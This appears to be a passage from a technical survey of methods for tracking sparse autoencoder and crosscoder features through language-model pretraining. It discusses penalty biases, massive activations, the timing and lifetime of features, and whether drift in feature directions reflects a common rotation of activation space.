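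Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tried several penalties on two checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, step 71,000 and the final one, using one seed and three values of λ. When they penalized each checkpoint's decoder norm separately, 13.4% of the features existed only at the earlier checkpoint with λ at 0.001, 0.15% with λ at 0.003, and 0.10% with λ at 0.01. When they penalized the combined length of the two decoder directions, or used a top-k crosscoder, no feature was exclusive to either checkpoint.

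The tool's penalty setting determined whether an eighth of the features appeared to vanish in the second half of training or none did. The exclusive features became rarer as the penalty grew, although shrinkage alone would make them more common. At the lowest penalty, more than 2,400 of the 8,192 features were active on an average token, so that code was hardly sparse, and decoupling may have affected the result more than shrinkage did.

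The penalty on the combined length has the opposite bias, so a crosscoder trained with it will tend to show features persisting across checkpoints. For decoder norms a and b, the penalty is the square root of a² + b². One feature with norms 1 and 1 has a penalty of 1.41, while two separate features, each with norm 1 at one checkpoint, have a total penalty of 2. The penalty also does little to shrink a small norm when the other is large.

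The main term in the penalty of *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* is the hyperbolic tangent of f‖d‖. It levels off for strong features, so it shrinks them less than an L1 penalty would. Near zero, tanh z is almost equal to z, so it shrinks weak features about as much as L1 would. The penalty is also a sum over checkpoints, so splitting a feature does not increase it. The researchers argue that the crosscoder should avoid splitting because it wastes dictionary entries, and they report seeing it only rarely, among very active features. Applying Latent Scaling to their features would test this more directly.

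### How a shared code can favour continuity

A crosscoder can also hide changes in what a feature responds to. Because it uses the same feature strengths at every checkpoint, each feature responds to the same inputs throughout, and only its direction and norm can vary. SAE-Track allows the inputs to change as well. Xu and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "firm" that at first responded to phrases like "hold firm" as well as "law firm", but by the end of training responded only to companies. A crosscoder would have to represent this narrowing as a change in the balance between two features, or miss it. When a crosscoder study reports that a feature kept its meaning, that result is partly a consequence of the method.

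Information can also leak from late checkpoints into early ones. Suppose a crosscoder feature is active on both "authentication" and "getRole()", which the model represents similarly only at late checkpoints. At an early checkpoint, each token's activation still differs from the average, so some decoder direction will slightly improve the reconstruction, and the decoder norm can rise above zero before the model has the concept. The linear probes wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a classifier can easily pick out two tokens in a space with thousands of dimensions.

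The crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* also started training with identical directions for all checkpoints. This probably matters less, because they still showed large changes in direction early in the model's training. To check for leakage, researchers could train an ordinary SAE on the early checkpoint alone and see whether it contains the feature. The paper compares its crosscoder with separate SAEs for each checkpoint, but on explained variance and the number of active features, and the crosscoder did about as well on both.

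### What SAEs find in an untrained model

Researchers who track features across checkpoints need to know how much of their result would appear without any training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with its checkpoint from step 0 and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread.

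A language model described 100 features per SAE, then used each description to judge which marked tokens really activated the feature. Scores on this task overlapped between the trained and random versions of the largest model, and differed more in the smallest models. Explained variance was also often similar between trained and random versions. Scores fell to chance only in a control where every occurrence of a token received a new random vector. One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given sentence, and a random network largely preserves that structure.

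Trained and random models did differ in the range of tokens that activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this range by entropy, which is low when a feature responds to one or a few tokens. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models and stayed low in random ones. Reproducibility also differed. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, a much smaller share of features reappeared across seeds, although the feature descriptions could still score highly.

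This especially affects SAE-Track, because its chain begins at the untrained model. If the result for GPT-2 carries over, much of the first dictionary depends on the seed, and each later SAE starts from the one before it. The backward chain is somewhat reassuring because it starts from a trained model. Repeating the whole forward chain with another seed would show how much the starting dictionary matters.

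### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have enormous values at certain tokens, often the first one in a text. These massive activations attract attention from other positions and spread the activations out along a single direction. Delisle and Tan found that this direction, the first principal component or PC1, accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers of ten models.

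One consequence is that explained variance says little about the rest of the activation. If PC1 holds a share w of the variation and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share outside PC1} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1 - w}$$

An SAE on Pythia-1.4B, where PC1's share of the variation (w) is about 0.96, explained 99.1% of the variation overall but left 22% of the variation outside PC1 unexplained. PC1's share was also above 0.9 in the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, the layers that *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* examined. The explained variances in that paper may therefore make its crosscoders look better than they are, unless the way the researchers prepared the activations removed the effect. If PC1's share changes during training, explained variance will also change, even if the concepts do not.

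Massive activations also distort rankings of features by importance. Suppose PC1 is the horizontal axis and an activation is (100, 0). A single feature with direction (1, 0) and strength 100 reproduces it. So do two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and strength 62.5 each, because their vertical parts cancel. Nothing about a top-k SAE favors either solution, and infinitely many other pairs would also work. If someone removes one of the two features to test its importance, the reconstruction becomes (50, −37.5) or (50, 37.5). This error is so large that the feature looks vital, even though another seed would have produced a different pair.

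Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This low reproducibility affects only the very top of the ranking. The features that jointly rebuild PC1 make up about 1% of a dictionary, and across all features, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random samples of features, in which such a small group has less influence. This helps reconcile the GPT-2 result with the finding that unstable features matter little.

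The correction is to remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains and add PC1 back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a counterpart from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also worked for top-k crosscoders. For Pythia-1.4B checkpoints from step 71,000 and the end of training, the share rose from 2.7% to 93%, while agreement across the whole dictionary stayed near 70%. Without this correction, the "most important" features that a study follows through training may be artifacts of the random seed.

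Researchers also trade one error for another when they choose a penalty. An L1 penalty makes the top features reproducible because it favors the single feature in the example, which needs a total strength of 100, over the pair, which needs 125. But it also produced the false chat-only features. BatchTopK largely avoids those but has the PC1 problem. In Pythia-160M, only 9.5% of BatchTopK's top 50 features reappeared with another seed, compared with 96.5% for ReLU with an L1 penalty.

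A claim that a feature persisted or returned is therefore most reliable when it holds under two methods with opposite biases. The table lists the main error of each tool and a control for it.

| Tool | What it shows | Likely error | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched by direction | Which features occur in both dictionaries | Features seem to vanish although the model is the same | Several seeds per checkpoint; comparison of subspaces |
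| SAE-Track | How the meaning and direction of each listed feature change | Old features persist because each SAE starts from them | New SAEs at several checkpoints; a second chain from another seed |
| Crosscoder: penalty on each decoder norm | At which checkpoints a feature contributes | Weak features disappear; one lasting feature splits in two | Latent Scaling; a repeat with other penalties |
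| Crosscoder: shared code | How the direction and norm change for a fixed set of inputs | Changes of meaning stay hidden; late concepts leak into early checkpoints | An SAE trained on the early checkpoint alone |
| Scores for automatic descriptions | Whether a description predicts when a feature is active | Features of untrained models score well too | The same analysis on a random model; token entropy; agreement across seeds |
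| Explained variance and importance rankings | How good a reconstruction is and which features it depends on | PC1 dominates both | A repeat with PC1 removed |

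## When do features form, and do they last?

The main tracking studies all observe training runs without intervening. They record when features appear, how long they last and whether their function changes. If ordinary feature formation explains these observations, a feature should appear once it can lower the loss, which may require other features to exist first. It should last while it is useful and fade when something else performs its function better. A result supports conceptual attractors only if it differs from these predictions.

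### From single tokens to shared meanings

Xu and colleagues divide training into three phases. In the first, initialization and warm-up, Pythia-410M has token-level features and many others that don't respond to anything recognisable. Concept-level features begin to form in the emergent phase, which the paper illustrates with checkpoints from steps 5,000 to 11,000. Token-level and concept-level features both stabilise in the convergent phase.

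Xu and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 256 features by how their strongest examples changed during training. Some features kept responding to the same token (maintaining), some moved to a different token or widened into a concept (shifting), and some began as noise and came to respond to one token or concept (grouping). They write that these patterns cover every path they observed. But none of the three describes a feature that ends up without a meaning, so the scheme describes how features form better than how they are lost.

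Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How LLMs Learn*, found a similar order without linking their dictionaries in a chain. They trained a new SAE on each of six checkpoints of llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mostly on English and Japanese, and labelled 100 features per checkpoint by hand. Token-level features became common first, and concept-level features later. Early features responded to random fragments in both languages. By the middle of training, more features responded to only one language. Late in training, features that responded to both languages became common again, but now they responded to text with a shared meaning. One responded to passages that define a term, in either language.

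In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) report the same progression in BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, the model had a feature for main verbs that responded only to English. Later features more often responded to several languages, especially those written in Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, perhaps because their agreement rules are more complex.

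The studies disagree about whether models have interpretable features at the start of training. Xu and colleagues find token-level features in untrained models, while Inaba and colleagues could not make sense of most of the features they labelled at steps 10 and 100. This may be partly because they studied different depths. Inaba and colleagues examined the middle of their network, while Xu and colleagues' main results come from an early layer, where less has been added to each token's starting vector. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* found that most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M already existed at initialization.

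We would expect this whole progression from ordinary feature formation, because only concept-level features require training to link different tokens. Two languages rarely appear in the same context, so there is less pressure to connect them early.

### Why a formation curve tends to rise

The progress measure of Xu and colleagues uses the 25 tokens that activate a feature most at the final checkpoint. These tokens form 300 pairs, and the value at checkpoint t is

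$$M_i(t) = \frac{1}{300} \sum_{j<k} \cos\big(x_j^t, x_k^t\big) - \overline{\cos}_{\mathrm{random}}(t)$$

The second term is the average similarity between randomly chosen tokens at the same checkpoint, so M is high when the feature's tokens are more alike than tokens in general. M is high from the start for token-level features, while for concept-level features it starts low, rises and levels off. The pattern was much the same in Pythia models of 160 million and 1.4 billion weights.

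Features for different forms of one word fall in between, partly because many of the pairs being compared contain the same form twice. If the 25 examples contain "utilizing" 10 times and "utilized" 15 times, then 45 + 105 = 150 of the 300 pairs compare a form with itself, and those pairs are similar even in an untrained model. The measure can therefore start at about half its final value, before the model has connected the two forms.

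A rising curve is also partly a result of how the method selects tokens. Even if activations drifted at random and never formed lasting groups, some tokens would be close together at the final checkpoint by chance. Those tokens would be further apart at earlier checkpoints, so a measure that selected them for their final closeness would also produce a rising curve.

Chance doesn't explain why so many of the selected tokens have related meanings, or why the curves level off well before training ends, although the falling learning rate might explain the levelling off. A fairer test would select the examples at a middle checkpoint and track them through earlier and later checkpoints. If the curve fell towards the end of training, that would mean the feature had formed and then dissolved.

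The same problem is more serious in *The Birth of Knowledge*, a study of Pythia-12B by Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025). They trained an SAE with 512 features on the final checkpoint and applied it unchanged to 24 earlier ones, using exam questions from many subjects. Fewer than 3% of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99% at the end. But the SAE learned the directions in which the final model represents information, so it would miss the same information if an earlier checkpoint represented it in other directions.

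In this record, the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have reorganised its features or that training may have become temporarily less effective.

The SAE could also have caused the drop. It activates exactly one feature per question, so a shift common to all activations could make most questions activate the same few features. The drop also appears at only one checkpoint. A new SAE trained on step 30,000 would show whether the concepts had disappeared. Without that test, the drop is not evidence of an attractor.

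### Most features appear early

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* can date features more reliably because its crosscoder learns from 32 checkpoints together instead of only the last one. The researchers distinguish two main groups of features. Initialization features exist before training, drop suddenly, recover around step 128, and then gradually fade. Emergent features mostly begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and peak at various later times. Because the initialization features fade soon after they recover, training does not hold them in place for long, and their recovery is weak evidence of an attractor.

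A study with separate SAEs also found most of the change at the beginning. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) examined seven checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They treated two features at neighbouring checkpoints as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. By their count, features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster per step in the first 1,000 steps than afterwards.

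The uneven gaps between checkpoints could produce much of that difference. The first gap is 1,000 steps, the second is 9,000, and two later ones are 40,000. Suppose the model never changed, but differences between the SAEs produced the same number of false new features in each comparison. Dividing that number by the gap length would still give a rate 9 times higher in the first gap than in the second, and 40 times higher than in the longest ones. The crosscoder evidence for early change doesn't have this problem.

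When a feature forms also depends on what counts as having it. *Learning to Read Out* examines the readout, the matrix that turns a model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 wrongly scores "is" above "are". Replacing only the readout with the one from the final checkpoint puts "are" ahead. The information was already in the activation, but the model's own readout didn't yet use it.

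In Pythia, the readout reorganises most between about steps 500 and 1,600, when most features also begin to form. The researchers also trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the readout. A higher rate made the readout develop earlier and closed the gap between information and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. Testing a model's answers can therefore make a concept seem to form later than it did, and the size of that delay can depend on the readout's learning rate.

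More complex features tend to peak later, but the trend is weak. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between complexity and peak time was 0.309, so complexity accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in peak times (0.309² ≈ 0.1).

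The order in which features form is clearer for a few well-understood types in Pythia-6.9B. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a certain token, formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction feature responds to the second "Harry" and helps predict "Potter". Features sensitive to the wider context formed over the same period as induction features.

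When "Harry" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Potter" by the word before it, so it depends on information from previous-token heads. Ordinary feature formation would produce the previous-token heads first, since a feature can't lower the loss before its inputs exist. That order doesn't imply hysteresis, because once both types of head exist, they can lower the loss on the same data whatever route the model took.

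### Gradual or sudden formation

Xu and colleagues conclude that most features form gradually. The crosscoder study measured how long each feature took to go from its first appearance to its peak, and reports both gradual and abrupt features. These findings are compatible because "most" allows exceptions. The same event would also look different under the two studies' measures.

The progress measure smooths out sudden changes in individual tokens because it averages over pairs of tokens. Suppose a feature's 25 tokens jump into a group one at a time. When 12 have joined, 66 of the 300 pairs are similar, or 22%. When 18 have joined, 153 pairs are similar, or 51%.

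Decoder norms can have the opposite effect, because shrinkage hides a feature's slow early growth.

Widely spaced checkpoints make it even harder to tell slow formation from fast. The crosscoder study uses no checkpoint between steps 34,000 and 47,000, so a feature that formed over 10,000 steps in that gap would look the same as one that formed in 10 steps. In any case, ordinary feature formation allows both speeds, since a feature may grow slowly as the model sees more examples, or quickly once the last part it depends on is in place.

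### How long features last

The crosscoder study measures a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. Most emergent features had lifetimes of more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts until the end has a lifetime of 66%. To exceed 60%, it can be missing from only one of those 21 checkpoints.

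Lifetimes measured this way are hard to compare, though, because nine of the 21 checkpoints are between steps 1,000 and 9,000. A feature present only during that period exists for about 6% of training but has a lifetime of 28%. One that forms by step 14,000 and stays to the end exists for 90% of training but has a lifetime of only 38%. Counting steps instead of checkpoints would avoid this.

Features look much less stable when studied with separate SAEs. Stecher and colleagues ranked the features of Pythia-160M at step 1,000 by how broadly they responded across tokens. In the broadest quarter, 43% survived to the end of training, compared with only 0.6% in the narrowest. Even if the two middle quarters survived at the same rate as the broadest, fewer than a third of all features would have lasted.

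Matching errors could explain much of this gap between the studies. A feature present at step 1,000 counts as surviving only if it is matched in five consecutive comparisons. If each comparison missed 20% of unchanged features, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, would count as surviving. The SAEs were also each trained on about 256,000 activations, while the crosscoders were trained on 800 million tokens, and SAEs with less training agree less across seeds. However, Stecher and colleagues did repeat their analysis with other starting weights and with longer training. The true survival rate probably lies between the two results, since matching SAEs tends to lose lasting features and crosscoders tend to preserve them.

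About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. At step 1,000, 73% of these features already existed in Pythia-160M and 59% in Pythia-410M. When a simple classifier compared one lasting feature with one other, using their behaviour at step 1,000, it picked the lasting one about four times out of five. It relied heavily on how broadly the features responded.

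Stecher and colleagues then removed all the lasting features at once. In Pythia-410M, this raised the loss by 0.52, while removing an equally large group of features with a similar range but less stable histories raised it by 0.14. In Pythia-160M, the increases were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping margins of error. Most of the effect came from features that mark boundaries between bytes of text, and less came from features with a readable meaning.

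A broad feature helps predict many tokens, so training keeps reinforcing it. This is enough to explain why the feature lasts, even if training has no second stable outcome. The study also provides little evidence about narrow concepts, because it excludes features active on fewer than 0.5% of the sampled tokens.

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) set stricter rules for deciding when a feature begins and ends. They trained a small image classifier for 300 epochs, or passes through its data, and looked for each feature in every layer at many epochs by checking whether the same images activated it strongly. A feature counts as present at an epoch if its similarity in some layer is more than half of the best match found anywhere else. It emerges at the start of the first unbroken run of such epochs that reaches a minimum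 length. It disappears at the start of a long enough run without it, if it does not emerge again later.

Requiring a run of checkpoints prevents one odd checkpoint, like step 30,000 in Pythia-12B, from counting as a disappearance. Järve and colleagues also started from features at many epochs, so they could find features that formed and later dissolved. However, the threshold is relative, so if a feature's best match has a correlation of 0.2, anything above 0.1 counts as presence. The rule for disappearance also treats a feature that vanishes and returns as not yet having disappeared, so anyone looking for attractors would need to record such returns separately.

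Features that formed early in training were short-lived in the middle and deep layers, but some in the early layers lasted much longer. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect also tended to shift towards the input, by up to about 2.5 layers on average in the regions with the strongest movement. The main language model studies follow features within a single layer, so a feature that moved could appear to have vanished. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet repeated the analysis with several seeds, and language models may behave differently. Still, ordinary feature formation is compatible with features that move or soon disappear, since the loss does not depend on which layer computes them.

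### Whether features keep doing the same work

A feature can remain in a model after the model stops relying on it. Bayazit and colleagues therefore measured what features do at different checkpoints, using sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. For a sentence such as "The octopi have", they compute

$$m = \log p(\text{wrong}) - \log p(\text{correct})$$

The indirect effect (IE) of a feature is the rise in m when its activity becomes zero. A positive value means that the feature was helping the model choose the correct verb. Removing thousands of features one by one would be slow, so they estimate these effects from gradients. The relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is then

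$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}$$

Each feature's values add up to 1 across the checkpoints. The table gives examples from crosscoders that Bayazit and colleagues trained on three checkpoints of each model. For Pythia-1B, the checkpoints come after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

| Model | What the feature responds to | Relative indirect effect at the three checkpoints |
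|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | The word ending "-ans" | 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 |
| Pythia-1B | Nouns of several words, especially in scientific writing | 0.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Pythia-1B | Prepositions | 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 |
| Pythia-1B | "man" | 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 |
| OLMo-1B | Plural nouns for people with certain jobs or attributes | 0.00, 0.50, 0.50 |
| BLOOM-1B | Relative pronouns in several languages | 0.35, 0.32, 0.32 |

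Some features lose importance, others gain it, and a few stay important throughout. The feature for "man" seems to lose importance and then regain it, which resembles a return to an attractor more than any other pattern in these records.

However, the numbers don't establish that the feature returned. They are shares, so they would be the same if all three effects were ten times smaller. The formula also removes the sign, so the feature could have helped at the first checkpoint and interfered at the last. And the feature may have existed at the middle checkpoint while other features performed its function. For example, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had 68% of its total effect at that checkpoint.

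Other features with this pattern also make it less likely that the concept returned. A feature for line breaks had almost the same shares (0.52, 0.03 and 0.45). Bayazit and colleagues note that features important only at the first and last checkpoints tend to be hard to interpret, and often respond to punctuation or random tokens. Training itself reduced the "man" feature's share, without anyone pushing the model away from using it, so training was not holding the feature's role in place at that stage. Ordinary feature formation can explain the change if the feature's usefulness depended on which other features were available.

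Bayazit and colleagues also tested how well a feature's decoder norm reflects its importance. They removed each of the ten most important features in each task and compared the resulting damage at two checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, this comparison had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative indirect effect and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm. Features that persist when judged by decoder norm, as most do in the crosscoder study, may therefore still change in how much they contribute.

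These results may also miss some of the model's workings, because information that the crosscoder leaves out can't appear as a feature. Replacing the original activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstruction raised Pythia-1B's loss by 0.03 at the first checkpoint but by 0.54 at the last.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* followed a similar task through all 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to ignore "desk" and make the verb agree with "teachers". The researchers compared each sentence with a version with singular and plural swapped. They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying the change in its activity by the gradient of the model's preference for the correct verb.

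Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase between noun and verb. Three of the later features were then, in turn, the largest contributor. One marked compound subjects and phrases such as "near the desk", while the other two detected the ends of such phrases, one more accurately than the other. To check the ranking, the researchers removed the highest-ranked features in one test and all the others in a second. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt the model's performance or restore it.

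Pythia-1B reached over 90% accuracy on subject–verb agreement by about step 2,000 and stayed there, but the set of important features kept changing until the end of training. Ordinary feature formation predicts this, because correct verbs lower the loss whichever features produce them. If the first feature to take on a role were an attractor in the strong sense, it should be hard to displace as long as the data still allow it. The features that replaced one another in Pythia-160M showed little sign of being hard to displace.

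## Why do feature directions keep changing after their meaning settles?

A feature can keep responding to the same kind of text while its direction in activation space changes. Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder direction during the training of Pythia-410M with its final direction. The cosine similarity was often low at first, rose quickly in the emergent phase and then levelled off. Many directions kept moving after the feature had acquired its lasting meaning and settled only late in training, which they call counter-intuitive.

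Some of this movement may come from the method. Directions are compared with those at the final checkpoint, so even random drift would look like convergence, as with the progress measure. Each SAE in the chain also trains further on its new checkpoint, which could move its directions even if the model had stayed the same. Training an SAE further on an unchanged checkpoint would measure this second effect.

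*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* also found drift with a crosscoder. In Pythia-160M, most features turned nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions around step 1,000. After that they turned more slowly, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after step 1,000.

If the whole activation space rotates during training, every feature direction can change without any change in what the model represents. Directions might therefore keep changing even if training holds concepts in place as attractors.

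### What a rotation changes and what it preserves

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. If the whole plane rotates by 90 degrees, the directions become (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each direction is now perpendicular to its old one, but the cosine between the two is still 0.6. A token with the first feature at strength 2 and the second at strength 1 had the activation (2.6, 0.8) before the rotation and has (−0.8, 2.6) after it, which is still 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second.

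Later layers take the dot product of an activation with their own weight vectors. If those vectors turn by the same 90 degrees, every dot product stays the same, and so do the predictions and the loss. But an SAE trained before the turn still uses the old directions. If its encoder uses the direction (1, 0) for the first feature, the dot product for this token falls from 2.6 to −0.8. ReLU turns that into zero, so the feature would seem to have vanished.

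Rotated copies of a model therefore have the same loss, like the pairs of weights whose product is 1 in the earlier example. This means the gradient neither rotates the space nor returns it to its old orientation. Random batches, the optimizer's rescaling and the learning of new features could all rotate it slightly.

Procrustes alignment measures how much of a change is a common rotation. Let A₀ and A₁ be tables of activations for the same tokens at two checkpoints, with one row per token and the average row subtracted. The best rotation is

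$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \| A_1 O - A_0 \|_F$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition on O allows rotations and reflections but no stretching, so R preserves every length and angle. There is an exact solution: if the singular value decomposition of A₁ᵀA₀ is USVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. Any mismatch that remains after this rotation must come from other changes, such as new features or different angles between old ones.

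### One rotation restores most of the reconstruction

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, applied this method to nine Pythia-70M models trained with different seeds. An SAE trained on one model failed on the others. In the later layers, its explained variance was below zero, worse than guessing the average activation. Applying a single rotation for each pair of models at each point in the residual stream raised explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

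McCann also studied a 104,000-weight toy transformer that tracks nested brackets. For each kind of model, McCann compared two checkpoints from one training run. The last column of the table gives the distance between R and the identity matrix I, which represents no rotation. A uniformly random rotation would be about 11.3 from I in the toy model and 32.0 in Pythia-70M.

| Comparison | Explained variance before rotation | After rotation | Distance of R from I |
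|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model, independent seeds | −1.53 to −0.58 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 10.8 to 11.3 |
| Toy model, steps 30,000 and 58,000 | 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.98 to 0.999 | 2.9 to 10.4 |
| Pythia-70M, nine seeds | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 | 32.0 on average |
| Pythia-70M, steps 3,000 and 143,000 | −0.86 | 0.73 | 16.8 |

The last row is the most relevant to drift. The rotation raised the explained variation from −0.86 to 0.73, about 90% of the way to the 0.907 that an SAE explained at its own checkpoint. However, 0.27 of the variation was still unexplained, nearly three times the 0.093 that the SAE left unexplained at its own checkpoint. New features probably account for some of the difference, since many form after step 3,000. A rotation also can't correct for changes in the length of activations.

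The distance also shows how far a typical direction turned. In a space with d dimensions, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

$$1 - \frac{\| R - I \|_F^2}{2d}$$

For the two Pythia checkpoints, the cosine similarity is 0.72, a turn of about 44 degrees. That fits the slower drift the crosscoder study found after step 1,000.

The average cosine counts all directions equally, including those the model hardly uses. At the input of the toy model, the distance between checkpoints was 10.4, which gives an average cosine of only 0.16. Yet the unrotated SAE explained at least 90% of the variation there. The toy model has nine meaningful tokens and a position code of six numbers, so its input activations occupy at most 15 of the 64 dimensions. Procrustes alignment can rotate the other 49 in any way without affecting the fit. McCann interprets the large distance as drift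 concentrated at the input, but most of it may come from arbitrary rotation of these unused dimensions.

### Matching directions in rotated models

McCann concludes that the rotations between seeds look uniformly random, but another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with that. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia model and matched their decoder directions. In the intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. If one model's features were a random rotation of another's, the best matches should average about 0.16, the level expected by chance for 4,096 features in 512 dimensions.

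An SAE's decoder directions have to add up to the model's activations, so if the activations turn, the feature directions should turn with them, as they did in the two-feature example. This counts against McCann's explanation that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame.

A shared starting point for the SAEs could explain the matches. If the program gave every SAE the same random initial weights and the decoder directions then moved very little, they would match across models whatever those models had learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, saw this slow movement in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. After 5% of its training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most decoder directions had barely left their random starting positions. They also trained SAEs whose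 decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting positions. These still explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs.

McCann's matches are compatible with only a small amount of movement. If two identical directions drift independently until each has a cosine of 0.96 with its starting point, the cosine between them will be about 0.96², or 0.92. McCann's SAEs may well have moved that little, because McCann trained and evaluated them on about 65,500 activations per model, while Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on 500 million tokens.

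Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with different starting weights agree much less, even when trained on the same model. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), only 1.1% to 3.9% of features in top-k SAEs had a unique match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. McCann used a different type of SAE, which tends to agree better, but near-complete agreement between different models would still be surprising.

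McCann does not state how the SAEs were initialized, so this explanation remains possible. The code is public, and someone could settle the question by repeating the comparison with a different seed for each SAE. If the matches persisted, the models would have to share many directions, and the rotations between them could not be uniformly random.

### How strong is the evidence for a common rotation?

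McCann applied the same SAE before and after rotation, so the recovery doesn't depend on matching two SAEs. But it was measured by explained variance, which is a weak test of whether individual features match. In McCann's toy-model control, random noise with the same average and the same correlations between coordinates as the real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. The rotated activations of other seeds scored only slightly higher, at 0.965 to 0.99. A rotation that lines up the main axes of variation could therefore produce most of the recovery even if the features differed.

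A better check is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. McCann ran the Pythia SAE on two models' activations for the same text and correlated each feature's strengths. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.08 before rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after. McCann takes this to mean that rotation accounts for most of the difference between seeds. But even at 0.44, one model's feature strengths predict only about a fifth of the variation in the other's. McCann did not report this check for the two checkpoints.

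The paper also lacks a simpler control for the checkpoint result. The average value and overall length of activations can change during training, and either change could make an old SAE fail. If correcting only those two changes restored the explained variance, a rotation would not be needed to explain the failure.

The evidence that the rotations are uniformly random is also weaker than it looks. McCann compared each rotation's distance from the identity and its eigenvalues with those of random rotations, and both matched almost perfectly. However, the eigenvalues determine the distance, so the two tests are not independent. A rotation that moves every coordinate one place along the list would pass both, although it is not random. McCann ruled out permutations of the coordinates separately, but other orderly rotations remain possible.

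In a post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann calls the checkpoint comparison the most dubious part of the experiment, because it covers one layer, one seed and one pair of checkpoints. Pythia-70M is also tiny by current standards, and McCann has not tested models with 10 billion weights or more.

No published replication of the checkpoint result seems to exist. The closest study is *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which compares models trained separately on different languages. A search for the matching text in the other language succeeded 0.2% of the time without alignment and 88.7% of the time after one Procrustes rotation. This test doesn't use SAEs, so the starting weights of an SAE can't have affected the result.

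The cross-lingual study also found that a rotation captures only part of the relationship. The rotation reduced the average squared error from 2.258 to 0.689, while an affine map, which can also stretch and shift the space, reduced it to 0.439. But the rotation gave better search results. Separately trained models can therefore share much of their geometry up to a rotation, so it is plausible that two checkpoints of one run do too, although the study did not test this.

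### Was the turn at step 1,000 a common rotation?

Nobody appears to have tested this. McCann's earlier Pythia checkpoint is from step 3,000, which is after the turn. Neither Xu and colleagues nor the crosscoder study corrected for a rotation of the whole space before comparing directions.

The turn may also be partly an artifact of measuring directions before the features existed. The crosscoder study compares directions for emergent features, most of which begin to form around step 1,000. Its crosscoder keeps a small decoder direction even at checkpoints where a feature is inactive, but that direction may have little to do with the later feature. Two unrelated directions in Pythia-160M's 768 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so comparing them would show a large turn.

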